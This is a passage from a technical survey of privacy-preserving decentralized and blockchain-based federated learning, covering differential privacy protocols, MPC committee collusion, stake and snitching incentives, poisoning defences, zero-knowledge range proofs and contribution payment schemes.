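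*Dropout-Robust Mechanisms for Differentially Private and Fully Decentralized Mean Estimation* (Sabater, Ben Mokhtar and Ramon, 2025) presents INCA, a protocol in which each user instead cancels their own noise. A hospital with a value of 5 might add lasting noise of 1, then send the total of 6 into the network in random pieces, such as 9, −7 and 4. Between pieces, it mixes what it holds with its neighbours' messages. The pieces add up to 6, so their temporary noise cancels out and only the lasting noise affects the final average. If the hospital leaves early, some error remains. Because each piece also carries part of the real value, the temporary noise can be smaller than in methods with pairwise noise. In the experiments, INCA lost less accuracy to dropouts.

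If no participant leaves permanently, INCA is about as accurate as central DP. Its privacy guarantee holds even if the attacker knows who talked to whom, controls some participants and reads some of the messages. Sabater and colleagues point out that network DP is more fragile because it assumes that attackers don't know about exchanges elsewhere in the network.

INCA's protection requires honest users to exchange enough messages hidden from the attacker. It can fail if users never change neighbours and the attacker keeps watching at least two honest users. INCA also computes only an average, so a training system would have to run it again for every update. *Privacy Preserving Gossip Learning* (2026) adds Gaussian noise to clipped updates and then averages them with a private protocol, but the average is correct only if every participant follows the rules.

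### How much of the gap closes, and at what price

Correlated noise is the best-supported method for training without a server. In tests with 16 users who stayed online, it removed at least nine tenths of the gap between local and central DP on MNIST, even in a ring, with one extra round of messages to exchange seeds. This result may not hold for thousands of phones, where long paths require more noise and users constantly leave.

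Network DP can also close nearly all of the gap, but only for well-connected networks and attackers who see little of the network. The travelling model is slow because only one user works at a time. At one second per step, the 20,000 steps in the housing test would take more than five hours. The theory guarantees the full benefit only if each user contributes about as many times as there are users, which would mean four million steps for 2,000 users. Gossip lets users work in parallel, but it needs several rounds of averaging after each training step.

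For a few institutions with many records, the gap may be small enough to accept. In DP-CSGP, a method by Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), each node simply adds all the noise needed to protect its own records. With $n$ nodes that hold $J$ records each and a model with $d$ parameters, the bound on the training error is of the order

$$\frac{\sqrt{d \ln(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt{n}\,J\,\varepsilon}$$

If a trusted party pooled all $nJ$ records, the bound would be $\sqrt{n}$ times lower. This factor is only about 4.5 for twenty hospitals, but it would be far larger for thousands of phones, which would also have fewer records each.

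DP-CSGP reduces traffic as well. Each node sends a compressed version of the difference between its model and the copy its neighbours already have. Whatever the compression loses goes into the next message. Zhu and colleagues proved that the error bound grows no faster than it does without compression, and in their experiments the models were about as accurate with much less traffic. Twenty hospitals could reasonably start with this method and add correlated noise if accuracy were too low. For phones, a server with secure aggregation and partial noise is still more practical.

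### What changes when every message is public

Network DP is more accurate than local DP because most users never see a given message. If the nodes of a blockchain post every message on the ledger, every user can read them all, and Cyffers and Bellet's definition reduces to that of local DP. Distance in the network then protects no one, because every user sees as much as a direct neighbour. In the ring of 2,000, anyone could subtract one posted total from the next to get the exact value of each user who had added no noise. To restore the guarantee, every user would have to add as much noise as in local DP, which would remove the gain in accuracy.

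INCA loses its advantage in the same way, since no exchanges are hidden from an attacker who reads every message. Encrypting the messages would help, but a ledger may still show who wrote to whom, while the analysis of the travelling model assumes that its path is secret.

DECOR's privacy guarantee allows for an eavesdropper who reads every message, so it still holds if all the messages are published, as long as the seeds stay secret. DP-CSGP's guarantee also holds, because each node adds its noise before it sends anything.

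## Can blockchain nodes be trusted not to collude?

MPC keeps records secret only if no more than $t$ nodes pool their shares, and partial noise protects people only if enough participants keep their noise secret. If the twenty hospitals know the operators, they can judge how likely these conditions are to hold. On an open network, they would depend on strangers who joined for the fee, can leave at any time, and may all be the same person. Stake gives such nodes a good reason to avoid provable faults, but does much less to stop them from secretly exchanging shares.

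### One owner behind many nodes

Suppose a network draws 19 nodes at random to train the hospitals' model under Shamir sharing with $t = 9$. Any ten of them can rebuild every record. If one attacker controls 30% of the network's nodes, an average committee contains 5.7 of them, which is safe. Some committees contain ten or more, however. In a large network, each seat goes to the attacker with a probability of 0.3, so the chance of a bad draw is

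$$\sum_{k=10}^{19} \binom{19}{k}\, 0.3^k\, 0.7^{19-k} \approx 0.033$$

The attacker can therefore read all the data handled by about one committee in 31. If the network draws a new committee for each of 100 training jobs, the attacker has a 96% chance of being able to read the data from at least one job.

A larger committee of nodes lowers the risk that collusion will expose user data. So does a protocol that stays private as long as one node is honest, because an attacker must then control every node in the committee.

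| Committee size | Chance of exposure if privacy needs an honest majority | Chance of exposure if privacy needs one honest node |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 2.7% |
| 19 | 3.3% | About 1 in 9 billion |
| 101 | 0.0013% | Practically zero |

These figures depend on the attacker's share of the nodes, which the attacker can raise with Sybil identities. In a network with 700 honest nodes, adding 300 fake ones gives the attacker a 30% share. Adding 467 instead gives 40%, which raises the risk for a committee of 19 from 3.3% to 18.6%, and adding 700 gives 50%. *ETHTID* (Stengele, Raiber and colleagues, 2021), a system in which a council of Ethereum accounts jointly holds a secret key, faces this problem. Ethereum doesn't check who owns an account, so the paper describes choosing a council with at most $t$ colluders as a challenge in itself.

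Raising the threshold makes bribery harder, but it also makes the secret easier to lose, as *ETHTID* points out. If 19 nodes store the finished model with $t = 9$, the model survives the loss of nine nodes. With $t = 16$, an attacker has to corrupt 17 nodes, but losing any three nodes destroys the model.

Networks try to make fake identities expensive by requiring each node to stake tokens. Arcium's *Sybil resistance*, a guide to its network of paid MPC nodes, gives the minimum stake as 1,000 ARX tokens per node, and more for some committees. Miller (2026), in *Understanding Arcium's $ARX Token Launch and Its Market Impact*, reports that the token traded at $0.40 to $0.43 on its first day, so the minimum stake was worth about $400 and 300 fake nodes would tie up about $120,000. But the attacker gets the stake back unless somebody proves a breach of the rules, so the real cost is having the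 money tied up while the token's price may fall. Arcium also requires nodes to be invited before they can join a committee.

Fake identities weaken partial noise too, though more gradually. For example, 100 nodes that each add noise with variance $0.02\sigma^2$ can tolerate 50 colluders. An attacker can subtract the noise of the nodes it controls, or never add it.

| Nodes the attacker controls | Noise variance left | Typical size of the noise, compared with the target |
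|---|---|---|
| 50 | σ² | 1 |
| 60 | 0.8σ² | 0.89 |
| 80 | 0.4σ² | 0.63 |
| 95 | 0.1σ² | 0.32 |

In the bottom row, the designers believe that $n - t$ is 50, but only five independent people are adding noise, so the actual ε is above 3 instead of the promised 1. Secret sharing fails much more abruptly. With a threshold of 50, an attacker who holds 50 shares learns nothing about the secret, but one more share lets them reconstruct all of it.

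### Faults that leave evidence and collusion that doesn't

Many blockchains assume that at least two thirds of their nodes are honest, and designers often apply the same threshold to committees that hold secrets. Rondelet and Kilbourn object to this second use in *Mempool Privacy* (2023), which studies committees that keep pending transactions encrypted so that nobody can trade ahead of them. If a node signs two conflicting versions of the ledger, the signatures prove the fault and the network can take the node's stake. But if a committee decrypts transactions early, there may be no evidence that it happened or of who took part.

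Naderi and Gramoli (2026), in *STAKE*, use such evidence to deter double spending. To spend the same coins twice, attackers have to send contradictory signed messages to different honest nodes. A member of their group can collect these messages, hand them in and receive a reward from the attackers' stake. Naderi and Gramoli prove that this threat allows a ledger to work with just over a third of its participants honest, provided that the stakes are large enough.

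Nodes can pool their secret shares without sending the honest nodes anything unusual. Ten of the 19 could exchange shares over a private channel, rebuild the hospitals' records, and then finish training the model correctly. If one person runs all ten, that person already holds the shares and doesn't need to send any messages that could be intercepted.

The colluders can also sell what they know. Boneh, Partap and Rotem, in *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing*, warn that a large enough group can sell a decryption key that contains no trace of who made it, which gives the sellers a "risk-free profit". They propose a scheme that makes a leaked key traceable to at least one seller. Tracing requires an investigator to obtain the key, so nodes could avoid it by selling decrypted patient records instead.

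### How nodes agree on who cheated

Wrong messages are easier to deal with. If the computation fails, a protocol with identifiable abort ensures that all honest nodes agree on at least one cheater. They can then exclude that node and start again. Baum, Melissaris and colleagues designed such a protocol for the dishonest-majority setting in *Cheater Identification on a Budget*.

Their method starts with tags that other nodes can check. Suppose node B holds the share 5, node A holds the secret numbers 3 and 4, and all arithmetic is modulo 11. B's tag is 3 × 5 + 4 = 19, which is 8 modulo 11. If B falsely reports the share as 6, the right tag would be 3 × 6 + 4 = 22, which is 0. B doesn't know A's numbers and so cannot work this out. (Real systems use numbers too large to guess.)

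A now knows that B lied, but the other nodes can't rule out that A made up the complaint. Baum and colleagues settle such disputes in three steps.

1. Before they begin, the nodes lock in the random numbers they will use, so that they cannot change them later. They also sign their messages.
2. If something goes wrong while they prepare Beaver triples, every node reveals its random numbers. The others rerun the preparation and look for a signed message that doesn't match. This exposes no records, because the preparation doesn't use any.
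3. When private values are involved, a node that sends one keeps its own random numbers secret, and the nodes that check it reveal theirs. An honest checker can then prove that it followed the rules and that the sender's message failed.

The protocol needs more traffic as the committee grows. With 19 nodes, each sends about 36 numbers per multiplication once the data arrive, compared with 12 or fewer in a similar protocol that stops without identifying anyone.

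Arcium's main protocol, Cerberus, builds on this design. Le Bel, Ibarrondo and colleagues (2026) write in *Cerberus* that inputs stay private and no honest node accepts a false result, even if all the other nodes are corrupt and break the rules. The protocol also identifies nodes that misbehave so the network can exclude them. It needs a public, append-only channel for messages and some way to hold nodes to account, and a blockchain can supply both.

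A public ledger matters most in a dispute. In private messages, a cheater can send different values to different nodes, and a node that sends nothing can blame the connection. When nodes have to post their messages on a ledger, everyone reads the same value or sees that none arrived before the deadline. A smart contract can then remove the offending node and take some of its stake. However, the ledger doesn't show whether a node was silent because of sabotage or a broken computer, so penalising silence will sometimes punish honest operators.

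For outsourced learning, people outside the committee must also be able to check the evidence. Otherwise, if 18 of 19 nodes are corrupt, the hospitals would have to choose between one node's report and the opposite report from the other 18. *MPC with Publicly Identifiable Abort from Pseudorandomness and Homomorphic Encryption* (Rivinius, 2025) presents a protocol that adds very little work for the data owners and produces evidence anyone can verify.

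A protocol that needs only one honest node to protect privacy still lets any corrupt node halt the computation, because every node has to take part. At an attacker share of 30%, 99.9% of 19-node committees contain at least one corrupt node, so the attacker could almost always interrupt the computation, even though the same protocol makes exposure almost impossible.

Excluding nodes that stop the run limits the damage, because an attacker with six nodes loses one each time and can stop the run only six times. But if the nodes hold additive shares, an excluded node takes its shares with it, and the hospitals may have to come back online and share their records again. Six interruptions could delay a day-long training run by almost a week. Arcium's *MPC protocols*, the guide to its current software, says that Cerberus detects faults and stops, and that nodes still have to be available for a computation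 to finish.

Identifiable abort also has no effect on nodes that follow every rule but pool their shares in private. Cerberus protects against such collusion only because it would require the whole committee. Identifiable abort cannot catch a participant who enters false training data either, because the protocol would process those data correctly.

### How much stake would deter a leak

A group of nodes that sells a long-lived key can profit from it many times. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When One Leak Pays Forever*, calculated how large a penalty would make such a sale unprofitable. Let $v_r(S)$ be what a group $S$ can earn from the secrets of period $r$, and let $R_S(t)$ be all the periods whose secrets a leak in period $t$ would open. Money that arrives one period later is worth only a fraction $\delta$ as much. The penalty $\kappa(S)$ deters the group if and only if

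$$\kappa(S) \ge \sup_t \sum_{r \in R_S(t)} \delta^{\,r-t}\, v_r(S)$$

The right-hand side is the value of a leak at the best possible moment.

In their worked example, the secrets of one epoch, a fixed period such as a day, are worth $50,000, and $\delta$ is 0.95. If one leak exposes every later epoch too, the total value is $50,000/(1 − 0.95), or $1,000,000. If each epoch has its own key, it is $50,000. The last column of the table applies this to the committee of 19, where ten nodes have to collude. This assumes that a larger group would not earn more.

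| What one leak opens | Penalty needed for the group | Stake needed per node |
|---|---|---|
| One epoch | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| Four epochs | $185,494 | $18,549 |
| Every later epoch | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |

Changing the key every epoch would therefore reduce the stake that all 19 nodes have to lock up from $1.9 million to $95,000.

The new keys have to be independent of the old ones. Shutter, a system for hiding pending transactions, derives each epoch's key from a longer-lived master key. As Lin and colleagues note, any group that can produce one epoch's key also holds enough shares of the master key to produce the other epochs' keys, so the penalty has to cover every epoch until the network replaces the master key.

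Lin and colleagues apply the same reasoning to federated learning. In POSEIDON, the participants train a neural network on encrypted data under a key they hold jointly. A group that can decrypt could sell each round's model or combined updates. One sale covers every later round if the key stays the same throughout training, but at most ten rounds if the participants replace it every ten.

This saving shrinks when the secrets don't go out of date. A pending transaction loses its value to a thief once it is public, but a patient's diagnosis may stay sensitive for life. In outsourced learning, the servers also hold shares of the same records in every epoch, so servers that collude to rebuild them in any one epoch get them all. New shares for each epoch would not reduce the value of that leak. Lin and colleagues note, in discussing secret ballots, that their formula gives only a minimum for data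 that is never published, because it leaves out what a leak reveals about the past.

A more serious limitation is that their model treats every leak as public, so the sellers always lose their stake and their place on the committee. When detection is uncertain, the deterrent is the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. If the network can trace only one leak in a hundred, the required stake in the top row rises from $5,000 to $500,000 per node, and if it can trace none, no stake is large enough. Undetected sellers would also receive the next epoch's keys and could sell those too, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that changing keys then no longer helps.

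Designers also have to estimate what the secrets are worth. For pending transactions, they can use records of past attacks. Among 196,691 attacks on Ethereum users that Lin and colleagues cite, the median profit was $24 and the largest was $20,084, so a stake based on the typical attack would be far too small to deter the most profitable one. Estimating what a buyer would pay for twenty hospitals' records is even harder.

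### Paying colluders to inform on each other

Even if outsiders cannot detect collusion, one of the colluders might report it. The report must include proof, or anyone could accuse innocent nodes. Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues designed secret sharing with snitching, in which colluders who rebuild the secret also produce evidence that they did so.

*Breaking Omertà* (Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) describes how to reward colluders for using such evidence. Every node pays a deposit in advance. If exactly one report arrives, the informer receives all the deposits. If two or more arrive, every node loses its deposit and nobody gets a reward.

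Suppose ten of the 19 nodes could sell the hospitals' secrets for $50,000, or $5,000 each. Each node has paid a deposit of just over $6,000, and an informer would receive 19 times that, or about $114,000. Each of the other nine colluders would have earned $5,000 but lost just over $6,000. Every colluder knows that the others are also tempted to inform, so it is safer not to join.

Colluders can respond with their own smart contract. Each member pays a second deposit into it, and the contract destroys the money if anyone informs on the group. Kelkar and colleagues call this smart collusion and prove that no reward scheme can withstand it if the second deposit is large enough, even if informers are anonymous and their evidence identifies every colluder.

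The scheme can, however, make collusion much more expensive to organise. If $t$ is the number of nodes that have to collude (not the threshold below it) and each deposit exceeds the profit per colluder by $\gamma$, the scheme resists any contract to which each colluder pays up to $(t-1)\gamma$. In the example, $\gamma$ is $1,000, so each colluder would have to be able to put up more than $9,000. If 1,000 nodes had to collude, the same extra $1,000 would protect against contracts to which each colluder pays almost a million dollars.

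The colluders can beat the scheme by agreeing that one of them will inform, collect the $114,000 and pay each of the other nine slightly more than $1,000 to cover their losses. A contract that holds a little over $9,000 of the informer's money is enough to enforce this. If the evidence proves that ten nodes colluded but not which ten, the nine honest nodes also lose their deposits, which help pay for the reward.

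Sybil identities make this problem worse, because one person who owns all ten nodes has no partner who might report them. By the same arithmetic, that person could report their own collusion, forfeit $60,000, receive $114,000 and gain $54,000 of the honest nodes' money. Rewards of this kind therefore need either evidence that identifies the guilty nodes or some assurance that different people run the nodes.

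Groups whose members trust one another are also hard to break up. *A Note Comparing Three Incentive Designs Against Privacy-Targeted Collusion* (Gong, 2025) compares this scheme with two earlier ones that allow for such groups. The earlier schemes can only limit the groups' size, and only for secrets that lose value as more people learn them. Medical records probably don't lose much value this way, since several insurers or blackmailers could use the same file.

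Evidence of collusion may not exist for model training. Kelkar and colleagues apply their approach to stored secrets, public random-number services and anonymous credentials, but they have no method for proving collusion in every MPC protocol. A training system would also need evidence of partial leaks, because colluders might use their shares to compute one patient's diagnosis without rebuilding the whole dataset.

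### Choosing operators by name

The hospitals could avoid much of this by choosing operators they can identify. One organisation could then no longer hold ten seats under ten names, and the hospitals could sign contracts with the operators, inspect them and sue them. An operator with a reputation may also stand to lose far more than a $5,000 stake. These penalties still depend on someone discovering the leak, but an employee or auditor is more likely to notice one in a known organisation than on an anonymous computer.

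Knowing who runs the nodes doesn't guarantee that the operators are honest. *Mempool Privacy* cites the Libor scandal, in which banks manipulated a benchmark interest rate, and similar collusion over foreign exchange, municipal bonds and metals. All of these involved established institutions with a great deal to lose. Separate operators can also depend on the same cloud provider, software or government, so one break-in or court order might expose enough shares.

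Even networks with stake tend to rely on judgement about people. Every committee on Arcium has an authority that decides which nodes to invite, and Arcium's *Permissioned clusters* advises these authorities to verify that the operators are independent. This reintroduces some of the central trust that a blockchain was meant to remove, because an authority could fill a committee with its friends. The hospitals can reduce that risk by choosing the members themselves.

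Arcium's *ELI5*, a beginner's guide, recommends honest-majority protocols for known operators and dishonest-majority protocols for anonymous ones. This is sensible when speed matters, since honest-majority protocols are faster and can keep running when a node fails. For records as sensitive as the hospitals', a better choice is probably a few named operators running a protocol that needs only one of them to be honest. The main weakness of such protocols is that an operator can sabotage a run, but known organisations have little reason to do so.

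### If the committee colludes anyway

Central DP still offers some protection if the committee's nodes collude. Suppose they pool their shares and read the hospitals' records, but train the model correctly and add the agreed noise. Someone who only downloads the finished model then learns no more about any patient than ε and δ allow, unless the colluders pass on what they know.

DP does not protect the records from the colluders, who have the original data, or from anyone who buys the data from them. Colluders who rebuilt the exact model could also publish it without the noise. To protect the records even if every node in the committee colludes, the hospitals would have to use local DP and accept a much less accurate model.

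## How can a network check contributions it cannot see?

A committee that cannot read participants' updates may keep them all secret and still produce a useless model. In a poisoning attack, a participant sends an update that damages the model or plants hidden behaviour in it. An open network has to reject such updates and, if it pays for training, recognise the useful ones. The usual ways of doing both depend on reading individual updates, which MPC hides and DP obscures with noise.

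### Why secrecy protects attackers

Suppose four hospitals send updates of 4, 5, 5 and 6 for a one-parameter model, and an attacker sends 80. The average is 20, far from every honest update. Robust aggregation rules reduce the attacker's influence. The median is 5, and a trimmed mean, which drops the largest and smallest values before averaging, gives 5.3. Krum, also common, picks the update closest to its neighbours. These rules need the individual updates, but under secure aggregation the server receives only the total of 100, which five honest updates of 20 would also produce. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) points out that secure aggregation protects confidentiality but cannot stop hostile updates.

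DP noise can hide an attacker even from a server that reads every message. Suppose 100 users train a model with a million parameters, clip their updates to a length of 1, and each add a share of the noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per parameter. Each user's noise then has a length of about 100. The server might compare updates by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. Two users whose updates were identical before noise would score about 0.0001 on average, and an attacker who sent the exact opposite would score about −0.0001. The noise randomly shifts each score by about 0.001, so the server cannot tell the attacker from an honest user.

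With less noise, the defences still work, but less well. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) notes that the trimmed mean protects less as noise grows, because honest updates spread further apart. In its tests, plain averaging and the trimmed mean both kept nearly their normal accuracy while attackers made up less than about 20% of the clients. When attackers made up 35%, accuracy with plain averaging fell to 32%. The trimmed mean declined more slowly and failed when attackers made up near 30% of the clients, the limit of what it trims.

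Clipping would at least cap each attacker's influence, but users clip their own updates and secure aggregation hides whether they did.

### Proving that an update is within bounds

A user can prove that a hidden update is small enough. The proof starts with a commitment, a published number that fixes a secret without revealing it. Pedersen commitments, a common kind, have the form

$$c = g^m h^r \bmod p$$

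where $m$ is the secret, $r$ is a random number, and $g$, $h$ and $p$ are public. With $g = 2$, $h = 3$ and $p = 23$, a hospital that commits to an update of 5 with $r = 7$ publishes 18. The 18 doesn't reveal the 5, because any other update would also give 18 with a suitable $r$. With a realistic $p$, hundreds of digits long, the hospital cannot find such an alternative and so cannot change its update later.

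Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their values. If a second hospital commits to 4 with $r = 6$, it publishes 3. The product of the two hospitals' commitments is 54, or 8 modulo 23, which is a valid commitment to 9 with $r = 13$.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces others of a fact about a secret without revealing anything else. Here is how the first hospital proves that it knows the number behind the 18.

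1. It picks two more random numbers, $a = 4$ and $b = 1$, and publishes $t = g^a h^b$, which is 2.
2. It receives a random challenge, say $e = 2$. In practice it computes the challenge by hashing the published values, so the proof needs no conversation.
3. It answers with $s = a + em = 14$ and $u = b + er = 15$. The random $a$ and $b$ hide the secrets. (Real systems reduce $s$ and $u$ to a fixed range so that they look random.)
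4. Anyone can check that $g^s h^u$ equals $t c^e$. Both sides are 4.

To prove that a number lies between 0 and 15, the hospital commits to each of the number's four binary digits, proves that each is 0 or 1, and lets others check that these commitments combine into the original one. It can prove in the same way that an update's length is within a limit, by showing that the squares of the entries add up to no more than the limit squared.

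Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo (2025), in *Armadillo*, built such proofs into secure aggregation. Each client encrypts its update and proves that the encryption is correct and the update is within bounds. The server adds up the encrypted updates that pass, and a committee of clients helps it decrypt only the sum. The server must follow the protocol, though it may try to learn about individual updates from what it receives. The main settings allow for up to 5% of clients cheating and another 5% dropping out.

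| | About 1,000 parameters | About 16,000 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time per client | 1.1 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Commitments and proofs | About 42 kilobytes | About 42 kilobytes |
| Total upload per client | 166 kilobytes | 660 kilobytes |
| Server time per additional client | 3 milliseconds | 15 milliseconds |

With 1,000 clients on a simulated network, an aggregation took 37 to 55 seconds. The best earlier system with the same protection needed at least 203 to 341 seconds, mostly because it waits for clients in 9 to 13 rounds of messages instead of three. These times are for small models, which Ma and colleagues designed the system to handle. Computing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so a client would need about two and a half hours per round for a model with ten million parameters.

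A limit on length also does not restrict an update's direction. In the example with five updates, a limit of 10 would exclude the update of 80, but the attacker could send −10 and pull the average down from 5 to 2. Ma and colleagues accept that more sophisticated attacks get past such limits, but they cite evidence that a limit set at the 90th percentile of honest lengths stops nearly all attacks that rely on magnifying an update.

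### Comparing updates without reading them

Several servers can run a robust rule under MPC. Users send them secret shares of their updates, and the servers compare the updates using these shares and reveal only the final result. *PRoVeFL* (2026) tested this with up to 200 clients. The workload for Krum and the trimmed mean grows with the square of the number of clients, because the servers compare every pair of updates. There are 4,950 pairs with 100 clients and 19,900 with 200. FLTrust instead compares each update with one computed from the server's own clean data. Its workload grows in proportion to the number of clients, and it needed much less communication. But to use FLTrust, the hospitals would have to find representative patient records that they were allowed to give the servers.

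Robust rules can also reveal more than an average does. *When Is Distributed Nonlinear Aggregation Private?* (2026) analyses networks that compute a trimmed mean from the overall average and the extreme values, so participants also learn the extremes. The hospitals' extreme values could come from the unusual patients who most need protection.

*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) addresses the risk that the aggregator cheats when it decides whose update to reject. The aggregator has to prove to everyone else that it followed the rule. However, it reads every update, so the method gives no input privacy against the aggregator.

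1. Each client scales its update to a standard length and publishes a commitment to every entry.
2. The aggregator adds up the scaled updates and measures each one's cosine similarity to the total.
3. It gives updates above a public threshold a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0, and commits to these weights without revealing them.
4. It averages the accepted updates and proves that every step was correct.

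Divisions and square roots are expensive to prove, so the aggregator squares the comparison. With $w_i$ for a client's update, $\bar{w}$ for the total and $T$ for the threshold, it proves that

$$\langle \bar{w}, w_i \rangle^2 \ge T^2 \lVert \bar{w} \rVert^2 \lVert w_i \rVert^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \langle \bar{w}, w_i \rangle \ge 0$$

A median would require a proof of sorting, which costs far more because the proof must not show which values changed places.

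Across three datasets and six kinds of attack, the method's accuracy averaged 2.7 points below that of training without attackers. The loss was 2.8 points for median aggregation and 4.1 for Krum. The same team's earlier method lost 1.8 points, but its steps are too complex to prove efficiently. Proofs took minutes and hundreds of megabytes at the sizes tested. Both figures grow with the number of clients multiplied by the number of parameters, so the method suits a few institutions better than thousands of phones.

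### Proving that noise is random

A party that adds DP noise to a published count can falsify the count by adding a convenient number, calling it noise, and refusing to reveal it on the grounds that doing so would destroy the privacy protection. *Verifiable Differential Privacy* (Biswas and Cormode, 2022) closes this loophole for counts by combining private and public coin tosses.

1. The party secretly picks a row of random bits, say 1, 0, 0, 1. It publishes a commitment to each and proves that each is 0 or 1.
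2. Only then do the participants generate the same number of public random bits, say 1, 1, 0, 1.
3. Wherever the public bit is 1, the party flips its private bit, which gives 0, 1, 0, 0. The noise is the number of ones minus half the number of bits, or −1.
4. Anyone can make the same flips on the commitments, because dividing $g$ by a commitment to $b$ gives a commitment to $1 - b$. They combine the results with the commitment to the true count, and the party opens only the noisy total.

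The party cannot control the noise because it fixed its private bits before it saw the public ones, and nobody else can subtract the noise because those private bits stay secret.

Biswas and Cormode found the method practical for counting, but it would be much harder to use in training. The number of ones among $n$ fair coins has a variance of $n/4$, so noise with a standard deviation of 4.8, the earlier figure for a single count at ε = 1, takes at least 92 coins. If every entry of a million-parameter gradient needed noise that wide, each training step would take 92 million coins, each with its own commitment and proof. Confidential-DPproof, which proves that DP-SGD ran correctly, has to cover batch sampling and the clipping of each gradient as well as the noise.

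Other proof systems have their own restrictions. Munilla Garrido, Babel and Sedlmeir (2022), in *Towards Verifiable Differentially-Private Polling*, used very short proofs for survey answers, but had to adapt the noise to whole-number arithmetic and programs with few branches. *PAC to the Future* (2026) extends the approach to PAC privacy, a different noise-based guarantee, and identifies overhead as the main difficulty.

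If each user adds part of the noise, they would have to prove that they added it correctly, unless the collusion threshold already allows for users who leave out their share. No such proof is needed if servers sample the noise jointly under maliciously secure MPC.

### Paying for work nobody can inspect

A fair payment should reflect how much a participant improved the model. The Shapley value, which *Measuring the Hidden Cost of Data Valuation through Collective Disclosure* (2025) describes among other scoring methods, is a participant's average contribution over all the orders in which the group could have formed. Suppose a model scores 50% with no data and the following with data from hospitals A, B and C:

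| Data from | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A alone, or B alone | 70% |
| C alone | 60% |
| A and B | 74% |
| A and C, or B and C | 80% |
| All three | 84% |

Hospital C always adds 10 points to the model's accuracy. Hospital A adds 20 points if it joins before hospital B but only 4 if it joins after, because their patients are similar. A's average contribution is therefore 12 points, as is B's. For twenty hospitals, an exact calculation requires the model's accuracy for more than a million combinations of hospitals.

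Such scores conflict with both kinds of privacy. To measure what one hospital adds, the network has to compare results with and without it. If those results are sums of updates, their difference is the hospital's update. The servers could compare them under MPC, but the published scores would still depend on the patients' records. One patient's record can affect all twenty scores, because each score depends on what the other hospitals contributed. Publishing the scores after each of 100 rounds would release 2,000 numbers. Even at ε = 0.01 for each number, adding the values gives a total of ε = 20, on top of the privacy budget for the model.

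User-level DP is designed to hide the difference one participant makes, which a contribution score is meant to measure, so it makes accurate payment almost impossible. A network can still measure the contributions of large groups, or pay everyone the same amount for a valid update.

Some blockchain designs reward accuracy directly. Rangwala, Venugopal and Buyya (2025), in *Blockchain-Enabled Federated Learning*, describe "proof of quality", in which the participant whose model does best on shared test data leads the next step. They warn that attackers can corrupt the test data or craft a model to score well on it.

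Peer prediction pays participants for agreeing with one another, so it doesn't need correct answers to check against. *Democratizing Federated Learning with Blockchain and Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Witt, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) proposes running it through a smart contract.

1. Each participant trains a model and uses it to label a public set of images.
2. Each posts a hash, a short fingerprint, of the labels and a random number. This stops others from copying the labels.
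3. A random-number service pairs the participants. They reveal their labels, and the contract checks them against the hashes.
4. The contract rewards agreement on the same image and subtracts agreement on different images.

Suppose half the images show a disease and honest participants label 90% of images correctly, with independent errors. Two honest participants' labels match 82% of the time when they label the same image and 50% of the time when they label different images, so their score is the difference, 0.32. Participants who always answer "healthy" match every time in both cases, so they score zero. Participants who guess at random also score zero.

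An attacker can exploit this rule with Sybil identities. Suppose one person controls 30% of the accounts and has them all report the same made-up label for each image. Two of these accounts always agree on the same image but agree half the time on different ones. They score 0.5 when paired with each other and zero when paired with honest participants, which averages 0.15, compared with 0.22 for an honest participant. The attacker therefore earns about two thirds of the honest reward per account without training anything.

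Witt and colleagues present a concept and report no experiments. They acknowledge that the scoring needs information about how labels are distributed, and that they have not decided who should combine the updates. The proposal includes neither DP nor MPC, and it makes each model's answers public, which attackers could use for membership inference.

### What recent blockchain designs enforce

A network can exclude fake accounts more easily when an outside authority knows who the real participants are. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar, 2026) tests a system called TBFL, in which a body such as a licensing board gives each hospital a signed credential. Hospitals post a hash of every update, and a smart contract accepts hashes only from credentialed senders. The system assumes that an attacker can create any number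 of accounts and send any update, but that the licensing body and the aggregator are honest.

The experiment divided 546,028 real hospital admissions among ten simulated hospitals, which trained a small model to predict deaths. The fake participants trained on real records with the outcomes reversed. The table shows the chance that the final model assigns a higher predicted risk to a patient who died than to one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

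| Defence | 5 fakes, 10 hospitals | 10 fakes, 10 hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.741 | 0.250 |
| Median | 0.883 | 0.186 |
| Krum | 0.889 | 0.113 |
| FoolsGold, which discounts participants with similar updates | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| TBFL's identity check | 0.872 | 0.873 |

The median and Krum fail when half the participants are fake. FoolsGold still works in that case, but its score fell to 0.464 against only five fake participants that sent random updates made to differ from one another. The identity check rejected all 15,785 attempts by fake participants to post an update.

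The identity check could not stop a credentialed hospital from reversing its own records. When the two largest hospitals did so, the score fell to 0.411. Combining the identity check with the median kept the score at 0.893. This was the strongest defence in the study, but the aggregator has to read every hospital's update to compute the median. TBFL implements neither DP nor MPC.

Tertulino and colleagues estimate that a round with ten hospitals would cost about $28 in fees on Ethereum, or 14 cents on Arbitrum, a network built on top of it. These estimates assume that ether, Ethereum's currency, is priced at $3,000, and fees vary widely.

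Balla and Lalis (2026), in *AuditFL*, let anyone join and use the ledger to hold the coordinator to account. A client pays a deposit to reserve a place in a round, then posts a hash of its update and stores the update elsewhere. It loses the deposit if the update never arrives or has the wrong format. The coordinator scores the updates, combines them and posts the result, and the contract divides the reward $R$ according to the scores $s$:

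$$\text{pay}_j = R\,\frac{s_j^{\gamma}}{\sum_u s_u^{\gamma}}$$

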